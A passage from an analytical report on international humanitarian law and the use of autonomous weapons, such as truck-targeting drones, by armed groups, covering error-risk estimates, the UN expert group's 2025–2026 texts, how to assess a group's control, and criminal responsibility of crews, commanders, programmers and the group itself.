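| 12 hours | 62% | 38% |

In this example, a supervisor would have to stop eleven errors out of twelve to make a twelve-hour flight as safe as one unsupervised hour. Shortening the flight reduces risk more than an average supervisor would, and it needs neither a radio link nor anyone's attention. But twelve one-hour flights carry the same total risk as one twelve-hour flight if nothing else changes. Short flights reduce the total only because the crew can check the road before each launch and cancel the launch if they see civilians.

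The formula assumes that encounters happen independently and at a steady average rate, that each carries the same chance of error, and that the weapon can keep striking for the whole period. Real traffic does not meet the first assumption, because civilians may arrive in a convoy, and a drone that misreads one truck in bad light will probably misread the next. For the same average number of errors, this clustering makes a flight without errors more likely, but a flight that does go wrong may kill many more people. The last assumption does not hold for a single-use drone, which can make only one strike and poses no further danger once it has hit an army truck.

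A sudden change in traffic matters more than any of this. If nearby shelling drives 60 civilian trucks past the weapon in an hour instead of four, the chance of at least one mistaken strike in that hour rises from 8% to 70%, even though the software is no worse. This is why the ICRC demands that users think about foreseeable changes.

The 2% figure would also understate the risk from the drones over the road. Their target profile is the outline of a truck, so they will match nearly every civilian truck of the same make. With *p* close to 1 and four such trucks passing each hour, the chance of a mistaken strike within an hour is about 98%, even if the software works as designed. A seller could still truthfully advertise that it almost never confuses a truck with anything else. An assessor therefore has to ask how often the system fails to tell lawful targets from protected objects, not how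 accurately it matches the profile.

The law sets no numerical limit on any of these figures. An 8% chance might be unacceptable if the crew could just as easily have used a piloted drone, but defensible if every alternative was more dangerous to civilians. The number of people a mistake would kill also matters, and the formula doesn't include it.

A mistaken strike is not automatically a violation. Sari notes that in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, the appeal judges of the UN tribunals based the test on what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the object from the information available. A crew may hit a civilian truck without breaking the rule on verification if it tested its software, limited the flight and checked the road. If it did none of this and had no basis for estimating the probability of an error, it cannot defend the strike on the ground that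 an error was unlikely.

### The UN expert group's text

States have tried to turn these checks into an agreed list. The draft that the GGE on LAWS, as the UN expert group is known, produced in December 2025 would ban the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" in the circumstances. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and asks States to secure this through measures that include:

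- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- limits on target types, duration, area and the number of strikes, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- timely deactivation, self-destruction or another way of making the weapon harmless
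- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only

The draft sets no figures for any of these. Nor does it require a person to approve each strike.

By July 2026 the restriction to military targets had disappeared. The ICRC asked States to restore it in a tighter form, allowing only targets that are military objectives by nature, and proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged delegations to keep the remaining measures and to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Delegates were still arguing that week about whether the text should mention the number of strikes.

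The text that States adopted by consensus on 4 September refers to "control and human judgment", the word order that Israel and Britain had supported. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the "international law applicable in armed conflict" when he presented the report to the preparatory meeting. The adopted text specifies how people exercise that control, lists measures for it, and requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

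Türkiye accepted the paragraph on mission parameters on the understanding that a weapon may still act autonomously within limits a person has authorized in advance. Under that reading, the drones over the road could select among trucks but could not switch to buses on their own.

Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. It still called the result a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

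Armed groups took no part in this process, so it matters whom each clause addresses. The December draft states that IHL imposes obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals", and that it applies in non-international conflicts. The draft's bans on use also cover armed groups because they name no particular user, but the same is not true of its practical measures.

| Clause in the December 2025 draft | Whom it addresses |
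|---|---|
| Ban on using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with IHL | Anyone who uses them |
| Ban on use where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Anyone who uses them |
| Ban on attacking civilians and civilian objects | Anyone who uses them |
| Need for context-appropriate human judgement and control | No named addressee, so in principle every user |
| Measures on chain of command, limits, mission parameters, deactivation and perimeter | States, which "should" ensure them |
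| Legal reviews, testing, training and measures against bias | States, which "should" carry them out |

The draft's clauses on making and transferring these weapons, and most of those on accountability, also address States. An assessor therefore can't find a group in breach of the listed measures, but the group can still breach the customary rules from which the ICRC derives them. If a crew launches drones without setting a timer or a boundary and without knowing who uses the road, it violates those rules by failing to limit the effects and take feasible precautions. The list helps the assessor show what the crew could have done.

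Türkiye's statement makes even the bans weaker evidence of new law. Türkiye interpreted every clause containing "must" as reflecting existing duties, which apply to each State only as far as it has already accepted them, and declined to recognize those duties as settled customary law. It is safer to cite the customary rules directly and use the UN text to interpret them.

The November 2026 Review Conference left the legal status of the text open. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. States settled for a weaker mandate to "elaborate" an instrument in those two years. JURIST reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Campaigners counted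 98 States that supported or were open to a binding instrument.

A protocol could eventually bind armed groups directly. Under a 2001 amendment to its first article, the Convention's rules apply to each party in a non-international conflict on the territory of a State bound by the amendment, though new protocols may set their own scope. If the drafters keep addressing the practical measures to States alone, the protocol would ban armed groups from causing uncontrolled effects without requiring them to take the measures that help avoid those effects.

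## Judging control across the whole group

One careless launch over the road is weak evidence about the group as a whole. The crew may have ignored a standing order, or every crew may launch the same way each morning because nobody has told them not to. To judge whether the group can comply with IHL, an assessor has to find out who sets the rules for using autonomous weapons, whether crews follow those rules, and how much of the group's fighting depends on the weapons.

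### Evidence from daily practice

A message in which a brigade commander refuses to release drones because of a wedding in the next village is much better evidence of control than a chart showing who may authorize a launch. The chart is weak evidence if every request is approved. Custody of the weapons also matters. If crews have to collect warheads from a brigade store before each mission, the brigade commander can stop them by keeping the store locked, but a cell with forty armed drones in its own barn can launch them without anyone's permission.

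The assessor can check whether crews obey limits by finding an order they had reason to dislike, such as a pause during the harvest, and comparing launches before and after it. If the group launched about seven drones a day before the order and none from the day after it, its leaders probably control the crews. If launches stopped in the north but continued in the south, the leaders may control only the northern units. Fog or a shortage of drones could also explain a drop, so the assessor should check the weather and the group's stocks.

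The easiest way to test training is to question crews from different units separately, for example about what the drone does when it loses its link and what else on the road has the outline of an army truck. If their answers are correct and much the same, somebody is probably teaching a common procedure.

An armed group needs to investigate failures even when everybody obeyed orders. If a drone kills a family because its target profile matches any truck of that make, punishing the crew will not prevent another strike like it. The group has to find out what the drone matched, change the profile or ground the drones, and tell every other crew that uses them. If another crew hits a civilian truck for the same reason six weeks later, either nobody investigated the first strike or the group could not pass on what it had learned.

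Where people broke a rule, the assessor should find out whether the group disciplined them. A crew that launched outside its permitted area is an especially useful case if it also destroyed several army trucks that day, because a group that punishes only unsuccessful crews is enforcing military performance rather than the law.

Armed groups will rarely run any of this from a headquarters. Sassòli notes in *International Humanitarian Law Applicable to Non-International Armed Conflicts* that their leaders, for secrecy, have much less direct contact with fighters than army commanders do, and that they leave more of the choice of weapons and tactics to people in the field. Rules that field commanders know, apply and enforce can therefore be enough.

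### Four ways a group comes to misuse the weapons

In *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups*, Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, examines why a group that has autonomous weapons might use them unlawfully. The article draws on research into arms transfers and into why armed groups break the law, and Kwik describes most of its findings as informed hypotheses. Because Kwik assumes that the groups are organized enough to be parties to a conflict, the analysis can explain why a party violates IHL but cannot by itself show that a group has stopped being a party.

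Some groups misuse their weapons deliberately, which is, if anything, evidence that they control them. A group that programs its drones to strike a market has shown that it can direct them, though this is also evidence of a war crime. Some rebels see little to gain from obeying the rules, because a government may try them for taking up arms even if they followed every rule, and some consider this unfair. Other groups reject IHL as a Western imposition. Breaking the rules can also bring a military advantage to a side that can't win a fair fight.

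Weak organization is another cause, and the one that most directly affects a group's ability to comply. Small independent units may have no common discipline or shared interpretation of the rules, and even senior members may never have learned the law.

A group may also receive weapons that are already unlawful or unreliable. Few groups have the engineers and lawyers to discover this. Kwik adds that a lack of expertise does not excuse using a blatantly illegal weapon.

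Finally, a group may misuse a sound weapon because it does not understand it. The Sudan People's Liberation Army obtained heavy weapons through trade and looting but lacked the training and maintenance to use them well. For software, Kwik gives the example of a program that can tell military from civilian vehicles, but only outside towns or in dry weather. A group that is short of weapons may use it in a town in the rain anyway. If the program is opaque, its users may not understand why it fails or recognize when it will fail again.

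A first mistaken strike reveals little about a group's structure, because the weapon may be bad and the leaders may not know what went wrong. By the tenth, they know enough to stop the launches. If the launches continue, the assessor has to ask whether the leaders were unwilling or unable to stop them.

### Could autonomous weapons make groups more lawful?

Kwik also argues that autonomous weapons might reduce violations. A group with better weapons has less need to break the rules to make up for its weakness. If the software is good, the weapon's attacks can comply with the law without relying on the group to apply it. A State that supplies such weapons will probably also send instructors, who teach military organization as well as how to use the weapons. During the Cold War, training that came with Soviet support gave some rebel forces the discipline they needed to fight governments.

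Kwik even says that other States might then have a reason to encourage the spread of these weapons to armed groups, but only if someone first deals with all the ways of misusing them.

The argument about weakness is the least convincing. A group that bombs markets to turn the public against the government has a political motive that better weapons would not remove. The argument about software assumes better software than cheap drones have. A drone that identifies only the outline of a truck cannot determine whether the truck is a lawful target. Outside instruction is the most plausible benefit, though a group that builds its own weapons would not receive it. An assessor can check for it by finding out who trained the crews and what the course covered.

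### What has changed since 2022

In 2022 Kwik thought that States would be the main suppliers of autonomous weapons to armed groups. Most groups seemed unable to afford them, and Kwik cited a 2015 price of about $40 million for a single Harop, an Israeli loitering munition. Groups could loot them, but the governments easiest to rob were the least likely to own any. Groups also seemed unlikely to make their own. A rebel group in the Philippines had once run a factory with 100 employees, but it produced rifles, side-arms and rocket-propelled grenades, which don't need the AI programming that an autonomous weapon does.

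Kwik expected most shipments to be large enough for outsiders to notice, which would give embargoes a chance to work, but acknowledged that this would change if autonomous weapons became as cheap and widely sold as ordinary drones.

Radin and Coats predicted something close to this in 2016, when engineers at the University of Sheffield had already made disposable drones with a 3D printer. The cheap computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone and the AI-assisted weapons work in northern Yemen seem to support their forecast. A drone with such a computer cannot replace a Harop, but it can still select its own target.

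Kwik's account still fits a group with a State sponsor. But a group that assembles its drones from commercial parts has no sponsor who can insist on conditions or send instructors, and there is no shipment of weapons to intercept. AI models may supply some of the knowledge that instructors would have provided. A crew could use one to design a test of its drones as easily as to write the targeting code, but it would do so only if it wanted to know the drones' error rate.

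### Gaps in what suppliers must do

The law requires little of any supplier before it hands the weapons over. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on conflicts between States, requires States to review the legality of a new weapon during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The ICRC thinks this duty extends to weapons a State makes only for export, but many of the lawyers Kwik cites hold that a State has to review only weapons it plans to adopt itself. According to the 1987 Commentary, nothing in the Protocol forbids a State from selling a weapon that has failed its review.

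Suppose a company builds truck-hunting drones that its own country's army never adopts. A neighbouring State acquires them and passes them to a rebel group without issuing them to its own troops. On the narrower reading, neither State had to review the drones. If either army has adopted the same model, a review should exist, and an assessor can ask to see it. But a review covers the weapon in general and the conditions foreseen for its use, so it cannot establish that the drones were suitable for a road shared with farmers.

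The law relies on the final user to catch an unlawful weapon. It is reasonable to expect this of an army with engineers, lawyers and a test range, but not of an armed group that has received a small shipment of weapons at a border crossing without those resources to check them.

The rules on training are weaker still. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must teach the law to their own forces, but no rule clearly obliges a supplier to teach it to a group it arms. Kwik finds no direct duty to provide technical training, even to a State's own soldiers. Some lawyers infer one because people who do not understand a weapon will probably misuse it. A supplier's legal liability for what the group then does is a separate matter.

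Despite these gaps, the group must obey the same rules on attacks whoever supplied its drones. But because of them, an assessor cannot presume that a State has checked a drone just because a State made it, or that a crew has been trained to use it just because a foreign army supplied it.

### What States left out of the UN text

The UN expert group could have addressed these gaps in September 2026. Its December 2025 draft had included clauses on making and transferring autonomous weapons. According to a UN transcript, the chair presented a revised report on 3 September that omitted the former paragraph 34. The chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that States already have. The matter could return in future negotiations.

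Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion of a paragraph that, in Austria's words, "contained manufacturing and other issues". Armenia raised a separate omission, saying it would have welcomed language on the responsible transfer of military technologies with autonomous capabilities and on the risk of their diversion to other users. Nobody in that exchange described the deleted paragraph as a rule on transfer.

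The expert group adopted its report the next day. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair presented the report to the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. The chair's summary covered measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, as well as responsibility and accountability, but did not mention transfer.

The text still includes legal reviews, but it does not settle whether they cover weapons made for export. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that each State conducts reviews "in accordance with its own obligations", according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. A State that believes it has no obligation to review exports can therefore continue not to review them. Türkiye also insisted that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. On that reading, a group that receives a drone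 with closed software has no right to the information it would need to check the drone for itself.

### Three groups that each make 200 attacks a month

The following figures are hypothetical. Groups A, B and C each make 200 attacks a month and have similar numbers of fighters. They differ in how often they use autonomous weapons and in what they do to control them.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
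|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with autonomous weapons | 10 (5%) | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Limits set before launch | None | None | Tested profile, small area, short flight |
| Means of recall | None | None | Working link and a lookout |
| Review afterwards | None | None | Every strike |
| Attacks without sufficient control | 10 | 160 | None, if the measures work |

**Group A** remains a party to the conflict under all the competing views, if it is otherwise organized enough. Its ten launches may all be unlawful, and the people who ordered them may be guilty of war crimes. But people chose the targets in the other 190 attacks, so the lack of control is not pervasive.

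An assessor who starts from civilian casualties could easily miss this. Suppose that half of A's drone attacks hit civilians and that 2% of its other attacks do. The drones then cause 10 × 0.5 = 5 incidents a month, and the other attacks cause 190 × 0.02 = 3.8. Someone who studied only the incidents would find uncontrolled drones behind 57% of them, although A uses drones in one attack out of twenty. A random sample of all attacks is much less likely to mislead. In a sample of 20 attacks from each group, an assessor would expect drones to be involved in one of A's and sixteen of B's.

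Counting attacks can also understate the danger from weapons that nobody controls. If each of A's ten attacks released 300 drones, and the other 190 were ambushes by a few riflemen, most of the danger to civilians might come from the uncontrolled drones. Besides attacks, the assessor should therefore count how many weapons the group released, how long they stayed active and how many people lived in the areas they covered.

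**Group B** is close to the kind of group Radin and Coats had in mind. It fights mainly with weapons that its members have not confined and cannot adjust, so the lack of control is typical of the group and not limited to a single attack. B's status as a party to the conflict is in serious doubt if the capacity to comply is a requirement. If that capacity is one indicator among several, B's command structure, recruitment and supply may still outweigh the lack of control.

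If, however, B's leaders can order the weapons out of use and the crews will obey, B can comply by withdrawing them. A decision to keep using them then becomes evidence against the leaders personally. Withdrawal would cut B's attacks from 200 a month to 40 until it found another way to fight. If the leaders have never given such an order, the assessor has to rely on similar ones. If B once grounded a faulty batch of drones, or kept a ceasefire for a week, its crews would probably obey a general withdrawal too.

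How quickly the order takes effect depends on how long the weapons stay active. If B's drones fly for an hour, the danger from them ends the same day. Suppose instead that each attack leaves behind one device that waits three months for a target. At 160 attacks a month, about 160 × 3 = 480 devices are active at any time. After the order to stop, about 320 remain active a month later and 160 after two months, and the last expire after three. During those months B can do little more than warn people and hand over maps. This is the only version in which B comes close to losing its capacity to comply even though its crews obey, and only temporarily.

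B's lawyers might object that a group cannot realistically give up four-fifths of its attacks. Sassòli offers them some support. Lawyers have extended many rules from wars between States to wars with armed groups, but before extending a rule, Sassòli would check whether a willing group could follow it "without necessarily losing the conflict". Sassòli also considers a sliding scale, on which better organized groups with stable territory would have more obligations than weak groups in hiding.

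The proposal would not make B's use of its drones lawful. Sassòli insists that any such scale must define the rules in general terms for categories of group and preserve a humanitarian minimum, since a weak group could otherwise claim that attacking civilians was its only realistic option. The scale could keep B bound by IHL, because B would still owe the minimum even if it could not meet the full set of rules. This is a proposal for reform, and Sassòli warns that armed groups might respond by claiming that they cannot follow most rules.

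Group C depends on autonomous weapons as much as Group B does, but it can still comply if its measures work. The share of attacks that use these weapons is therefore a poor indicator of control. It mostly indicates how much harm would follow if control failed.

The assessor still has to check that C carries out the measures in its rulebook. C launches 160 attacks a month, or 1,920 a year. If it has never cancelled a launch or recalled a drone in a year, either it chooses its targets extraordinarily well or nobody is monitoring the attacks. C's control is also fragile. If all its drones run the same program, one faulty update could affect every launch until somebody notices, so C's review has to be fast enough to catch the fault and ground the whole fleet. If C loses its lookouts and radio links because of the army's shelling but keeps launching as before, its control may be no better than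 B's within a week.

No court has said what share of attacks must be uncontrolled before the lack of control counts as pervasive, and a cut-off such as 50% would be arbitrary. The spread of uncontrolled attacks across units and months is more informative. If one brigade makes all 160 uncontrolled launches and four others make none, the most likely problem is that brigade's commander, and how the group's leaders respond to that commander is better evidence about the group than the total number of launches. If every brigade makes uncontrolled launches for a year, they are a practice of the whole group.

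### How a group can regain control

A State that arms a group has the most leverage over it. It can test the weapons before delivery, train the crews, and threaten to stop supplies if the group attacks unlawfully. Kwik argues that even a sponsor with no concern for civilians might agree to provide technical training, because trained crews waste fewer expensive weapons. Crews would need to learn how to interpret reliability figures. They would also need to know that software can fail badly outside the conditions it was built for, often in ways unlike human mistakes, and that nobody may be able to explain these failures.

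Existing arms-control law helps only in part. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids a State to transfer weapons if it knows that the recipient would use them to commit certain international crimes, and requires it to assess the risk beforehand. Kwik points out that the ban does not cover most misuse caused by ignorance, since nobody can know in advance that it will happen. He proposes that future agreements require suppliers to provide technical training. For weapons sold commercially, he suggests legal review before sale and training for buyers, but these measures would be very hard to apply to a small computer with many civilian uses.

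Legal training can reach groups that have no sponsor. The ICRC and Geneva Call, a Swiss organization that works with armed groups, both provide it, and Geneva Call has produced quizzes for mobile phones. Sassòli thinks such training works only if it shows fighters how to solve the problems they will meet. He prefers a two-page code on a group's own situation to a general promise to respect the Geneva Conventions. For the crew above the road, the code might explain when to cancel a launch. Governments tend to dislike such training because teaching rebels to distinguish civilians from soldiers also implies that they may target soldiers.

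Training improves what crews know, while a public commitment gives leaders a reason to make crews apply that knowledge. The record on landmines is the most relevant, because anti-personnel mines are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. Armed groups cannot join the treaty that bans these mines, so Geneva Call invites them to sign a "Deed of Commitment" to give the mines up. It negotiates the deed with the group's military leaders, who usually sign it in Geneva, where the canton archives it. The deed does not change the group's legal status, but Sassòli observes that leaders go home feeling like serious parties to a conflict and do not want their fighters to embarrass them.

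By about 2019, 52 armed groups had signed the deed on mines, 26 had signed one on protecting children, and 24 had signed one on sexual violence and gender discrimination. Sassòli reports that nobody had found a signatory violating the mine ban.

That record is encouraging evidence that leaders can take a whole class of weapon out of use. But the evidence is limited, because the worst violators had not signed and Geneva Call often needs the government's consent to investigate an alleged breach, which it often does not get. Giving up mines may also have been a smaller loss for many signatories than giving up 160 attacks a month would be for B.

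B might accept a narrower pledge, such as never launching without a timer, never using a profile that matches people, and logging every launch. This would be harder to verify than a ban, because a freshly laid mine is proof of a breach, but a drone with a ten-minute timer looks the same as one without. Sassòli advises Geneva Call to accept only commitments that it can monitor, so B would have to open its workshops, software and logs to inspectors. The UN Security Council already ties verification to an incentive. It lists parties to conflicts that commit grave violations against children, asks them to agree on action plans, and removes a party only after verifying that it has carried out its plan. If B let inspectors verify its pledge in the same way, an assessor would have much better evidence of B's control than its leaders' word.

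## Who is responsible once the weapon has been deployed

Even a closely supervised drone may kill civilians, and States agree that somebody other than the drone must then answer for it. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, States, parties to armed conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because responsibility cannot pass to machines. At the group's final session, Peru's delegate welcomed the same principle in the draft final report, according to a United Nations transcript. *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (Cottier, 2023), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, treats the weapon as a tool and the person who commits a war crime with it as the criminal.

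The draft's opening clause on accountability covers armed groups because they are parties to armed conflict. The clauses after it impose duties only on States, which must ensure individual accountability, investigate incidents, and suppress violations by people or on territory under their jurisdiction. A government that has lost territory to rebels would have to suppress violations there without any police on the ground, while the rebels who control the territory would have no comparable duty under the draft.

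Individuals and States are held responsible under different rules. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, examines criminal law, which punishes individuals for serious violations, and the law of State responsibility, under which a State answers for any breach by those who act for it. Criminal law applies to members of an armed group much as it does to soldiers. The law of State responsibility does not apply to the group itself, though it may apply to a State that arms it.

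### The crew and whoever ordered the launch

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians who take no direct part in hostilities, whether the war is between States or involves an armed group. The prosecution does not have to prove that the attack killed or injured anyone, whereas Additional Protocol I requires death or injury. Bo and colleagues explain that this difference matters for autonomous weapons because opaque software can make it harder to prove what caused a death.

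A crew that loads the outline of a civilian bus into a drone as its target and launches it has plainly committed the crime. A crew that hopes to hit soldiers but is practically certain that the drone will hit civilians has probably committed it too. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the Lubanga case, the International Criminal Court's appeal judges interpreted that knowledge as virtual certainty.

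If the crew of the drones over the road knew both the traffic and the target profile, it would struggle to deny knowing that the drones would hit a civilian truck. But a crew using well-tested software with an 8% risk of a mistaken strike is not virtually certain that a mistaken strike will happen.

The leader who orders the launches may know more than any one crew. If each of a hundred launches carries an independent 8% risk of hitting civilians, the chance that at least one does is above 99.9%. It is unclear whether this statistical knowledge amounts to intent. A general who orders a thousand air strikes is also sure that some will go wrong, and the law does not treat that knowledge alone as directing attacks against civilians. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the leader kept ordering launches after learning of a particular fault, such as software that mistakes ambulances for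 army trucks.

Some unlawful attacks by armed groups are not crimes that the International Criminal Court can try. The Rome Statute criminalizes attacks that cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but only in wars between States. If an armed group's drone correctly hits an army truck parked beside a crowded market, the crew may have violated the rule of proportionality without committing a crime the Court can try, unless the evidence shows that the crew was aiming at the market. National courts may have wider powers. Germany's code of international crimes, for example, covers disproportionate attacks in both international and non-international armed conflicts.

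Bo and colleagues also find that neither the Rome Statute nor Additional Protocol I defines a separate crime of indiscriminate attack for breaches of the rule of distinction. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime either, but it can help to prove intent. If a crew never tested its drone, never looked at the road and set no time limit, a judge may infer that the crew was willing to hit whoever came along.

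### Whether recklessness is enough

Many crews that misuse autonomous weapons will neither want to kill civilians nor be certain of doing so. They know that their drone might hit a family's truck, and they launch it anyway. Common-law systems call this recklessness if the risk was unjustified. Civil-law systems have a related concept, dolus eventualis, which usually requires that the person also accepted the possible harm or was indifferent to it. A crew that takes an unjustified risk while hoping that nobody will die is reckless but may not meet the civil-law test.

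| What the crew thought at launch | UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted to hit civilians | Enough | Enough |
| It was practically certain to hit civilians | Enough | Enough |
| It knew of a serious risk and took it | Enough | Disputed |
| It overlooked a risk it should have seen | Not enough | Not enough |
| It could not have foreseen the danger | Not enough | Not enough |

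In the cases of Karadžić and of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, the tribunals held that "wilfully", the word used in Additional Protocol I, includes recklessness but not negligence. The Rome Statute uses "intentionally" instead. Bo and colleagues report that many scholars think Article 30 of the Statute generally excludes recklessness, but whether it covers dolus eventualis remains unsettled. Those who think it does can argue that Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided", so a particular crime may have its own standard. The words "will occur" in Article 30 are a serious obstacle to their view, because a crew that takes a risk knows only that a consequence may occur.

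An assessor preparing a case for the International Criminal Court should therefore look for proof that the crew was nearly certain the harm would occur. A commission of inquiry can report that a crew was reckless under the tribunals' standard, even if the Court might acquit.

What a crew can be held to have known depends partly on what it was required to find out. Some lawyers think that users need technical knowledge of how an autonomous weapon reaches its results, while others think they need only understand its likely effects in the particular attack. Bo and colleagues accept that nobody can know everything. A soldier may assume that the engineers tested the weapon properly and that the manual is right, but if the soldier ignores the manual, prosecutors can use that as evidence of intent or knowledge. Most armed groups have less to rely on. A crew whose drone came without instructions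 cannot plausibly claim to have trusted the experts.

This focus on knowledge can give an advantage to crews that don't test their drones. Testing shows a crew how often its drone makes mistakes and produces records that a prosecutor can use, whereas a crew that never tests may truthfully say it didn't know. Judges can limit this advantage by treating deliberate ignorance as evidence that the crew suspected what testing would show, but they can't do so if the crew was merely careless.

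Carelessness is easier to punish in a national court. A prosecutor who cannot prove a war crime may still be able to charge a crew with manslaughter, because members of an armed group lack the immunity that soldiers have in a war between States.

### Commanders

A leader who orders a crew to attack civilians is guilty of ordering the crime. Article 28 of the Rome Statute deals with leaders who gave no such order but failed to control their forces properly. It applies if forces under the leader's effective control committed crimes and the leader knew or should have known about them but did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, punish them or report them to the authorities. It covers anyone "effectively acting as a military commander", so a rebel leader needs no official rank.

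In 2002, troops from Jean-Pierre Bemba's Congolese rebel movement crossed into the Central African Republic to help its president defeat a coup attempt, and some of them murdered, raped and pillaged. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Bemba under Article 28 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority found that some of the convictions went beyond the charges, and that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of commanding troops while in a different country. A commander must take the measures that are necessary and reasonable in the circumstances, not every measure that seems possible in hindsight.

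The acquittal will help leaders who are far from the launch sites and have poor communications, but less so if simple measures were available to them. A leader who could not reach the crews by radio for a week might still have been able to lock the warhead store, stop the next delivery of drones or send someone to investigate.

Some lawyers have suggested that an autonomous weapon resembles a human subordinate, which would make its user responsible under Article 28 for failing to prevent its "crimes". Bo and colleagues argue against this because a commander is responsible under the doctrine only if a subordinate has committed an offence, which requires a guilty mind. A drone has no intentions, nobody can punish it, and the Rome Statute applies only to natural persons. The UN expert group also agreed in 2019 that people should not anthropomorphize these systems. *New and Emerging Terminologies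 in Ethical AI Principles* (Kgomosotho, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, warns more generally against using "commander" and "command responsibility" in ways that depart from international criminal law.

Under Article 28, the commander's responsibility depends on the guilt of subordinates, in this case the crew. Suppose a crew honestly believes that its drones can tell army trucks from civilian ones. The commander has seen reports that they cannot, but does not pass them on. If the drones then hit a family, the crew had no criminal intent, so there is no crime for which the commander could be held responsible under this article. The "should have known" standard does not change this, because it concerns knowledge of a subordinate's crime. The prosecutor would have to charge the commander directly with attacking civilians through a crew that did not know it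 was doing so, and prove the commander's own intent.

Article 28 becomes more useful after repeated strikes. If the crew has seen its drones hit three civilian trucks and launches again without changing anything, it may be certain enough of the result to be guilty. A commander who receives reports of those strikes then has a duty to act.

Lawyers also disagree about what "effective control" means. One proposal would require the commander to constantly monitor the weapon in real time and be able to change its instructions or abort the operation. This test makes sense if the weapon is the commander's subordinate, but if the crew is the subordinate, the commander needs only the practical ability to make the crew obey. If the test also required control over the weapon in that case, commanders could avoid responsibility by buying weapons that nobody can recall.

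### Programmers

Months before the launch, programmers may have made the decisions that led to a strike. Bo and colleagues describe whether programmers are liable for war crimes committed by users as a novel question. The answer depends mainly on what the programmers knew and how close they were to the attack.

In many armed groups the programmer will be a member who works in the group's workshop and adjusts the target profile before a mission. If the programmer writes a profile to match ambulances and the crew knows it, the programmer and crew are probably committing the crime together. If the crew thinks the profile matches only armoured vehicles, the crew may be innocent. The programmer could still be guilty, because the Rome Statute covers crimes that someone commits through another person, even if that other person is not criminally responsible.

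An outside programmer is more likely to face a charge of assisting the crime. The Rome Statute counts "providing the means" for a crime as assistance, but only if the helper acts for the purpose of facilitating it. A freelancer who sells guidance code to rebels and suspects that they are careless with civilians has a different purpose, which is to get paid. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only that the helper knew the assistance would contribute to a crime, which would cover more suppliers. In 1946, a British military court similarly convicted Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher, whose firm had supplied poison gas to concentration camps, because they knew that the SS was using it to kill people.

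Neither standard covers someone who published image-recognition software for farmers and learned years later that a rebel group had put it in a drone. A programmer can be liable for assisting a crime long before it happens, but the prosecution must still link the assistance to an armed conflict and to a crime that the programmer had in mind. The more general the software and the longer the gap before the crime, the harder this link is to prove. If the group had an AI model write the code, the people to investigate are those who requested, tested and decided to use it.

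### The group itself

Cottier wants investigators to be able to trace an unlawful strike to the people who designed, built, programmed or deployed the weapon, and "ultimately to the user State". When an armed group uses the weapon, there is no user State. The group as a whole has duties under IHL, but there are no settled rules on what happens if it breaks them.

The International Criminal Court cannot try an armed group, because it has jurisdiction only over individuals. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between States. According to the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, armed groups are arguably responsible for what their members do, but the consequences of that responsibility are unclear. When the UN's International Law Commission drafted the rules on State responsibility in 2001, it acknowledged that a rebel movement might be responsible for its own violations, but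 left the subject out of those rules.

Under the rules on State responsibility, if a rebel movement becomes the new government of a State, its earlier conduct counts as the conduct of that State. Victims of the drones over the road could then hold the State responsible, at least in law. If the movement loses, these rules do not make it fully answerable, and victims may be able to pursue only its imprisoned leaders and whatever property the government has seized.

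In the meantime, a commission of inquiry can still find that the group violated IHL, and the Security Council can impose sanctions on it. A peace process can go further and lead the group to acknowledge its responsibility. In 2002 the FARC fired an improvised gas-cylinder bomb, an inaccurate weapon, in the Colombian town of Bojayá. It hit a church where people were sheltering from the fighting and killed dozens of civilians. Thirteen years later, during peace talks, FARC leaders went to the town and acknowledged the organization's responsibility. A group could likewise acknowledge responsibility for harm caused by its drones, whether or not any court could identify a guilty crew member.

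The group's responsibility also matters because different members may each know part of what went wrong. Suppose a technician knows that the target profile matches ordinary trucks, a lookout knows that civilians use the road, and the crew knows neither. Criminal law will not combine their knowledge to find that any one of them had a guilty mind. An assessor can still conclude that the group failed to take feasible precautions, because it had all the information it needed but no procedure for bringing it together.

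### The State that supplied the weapon

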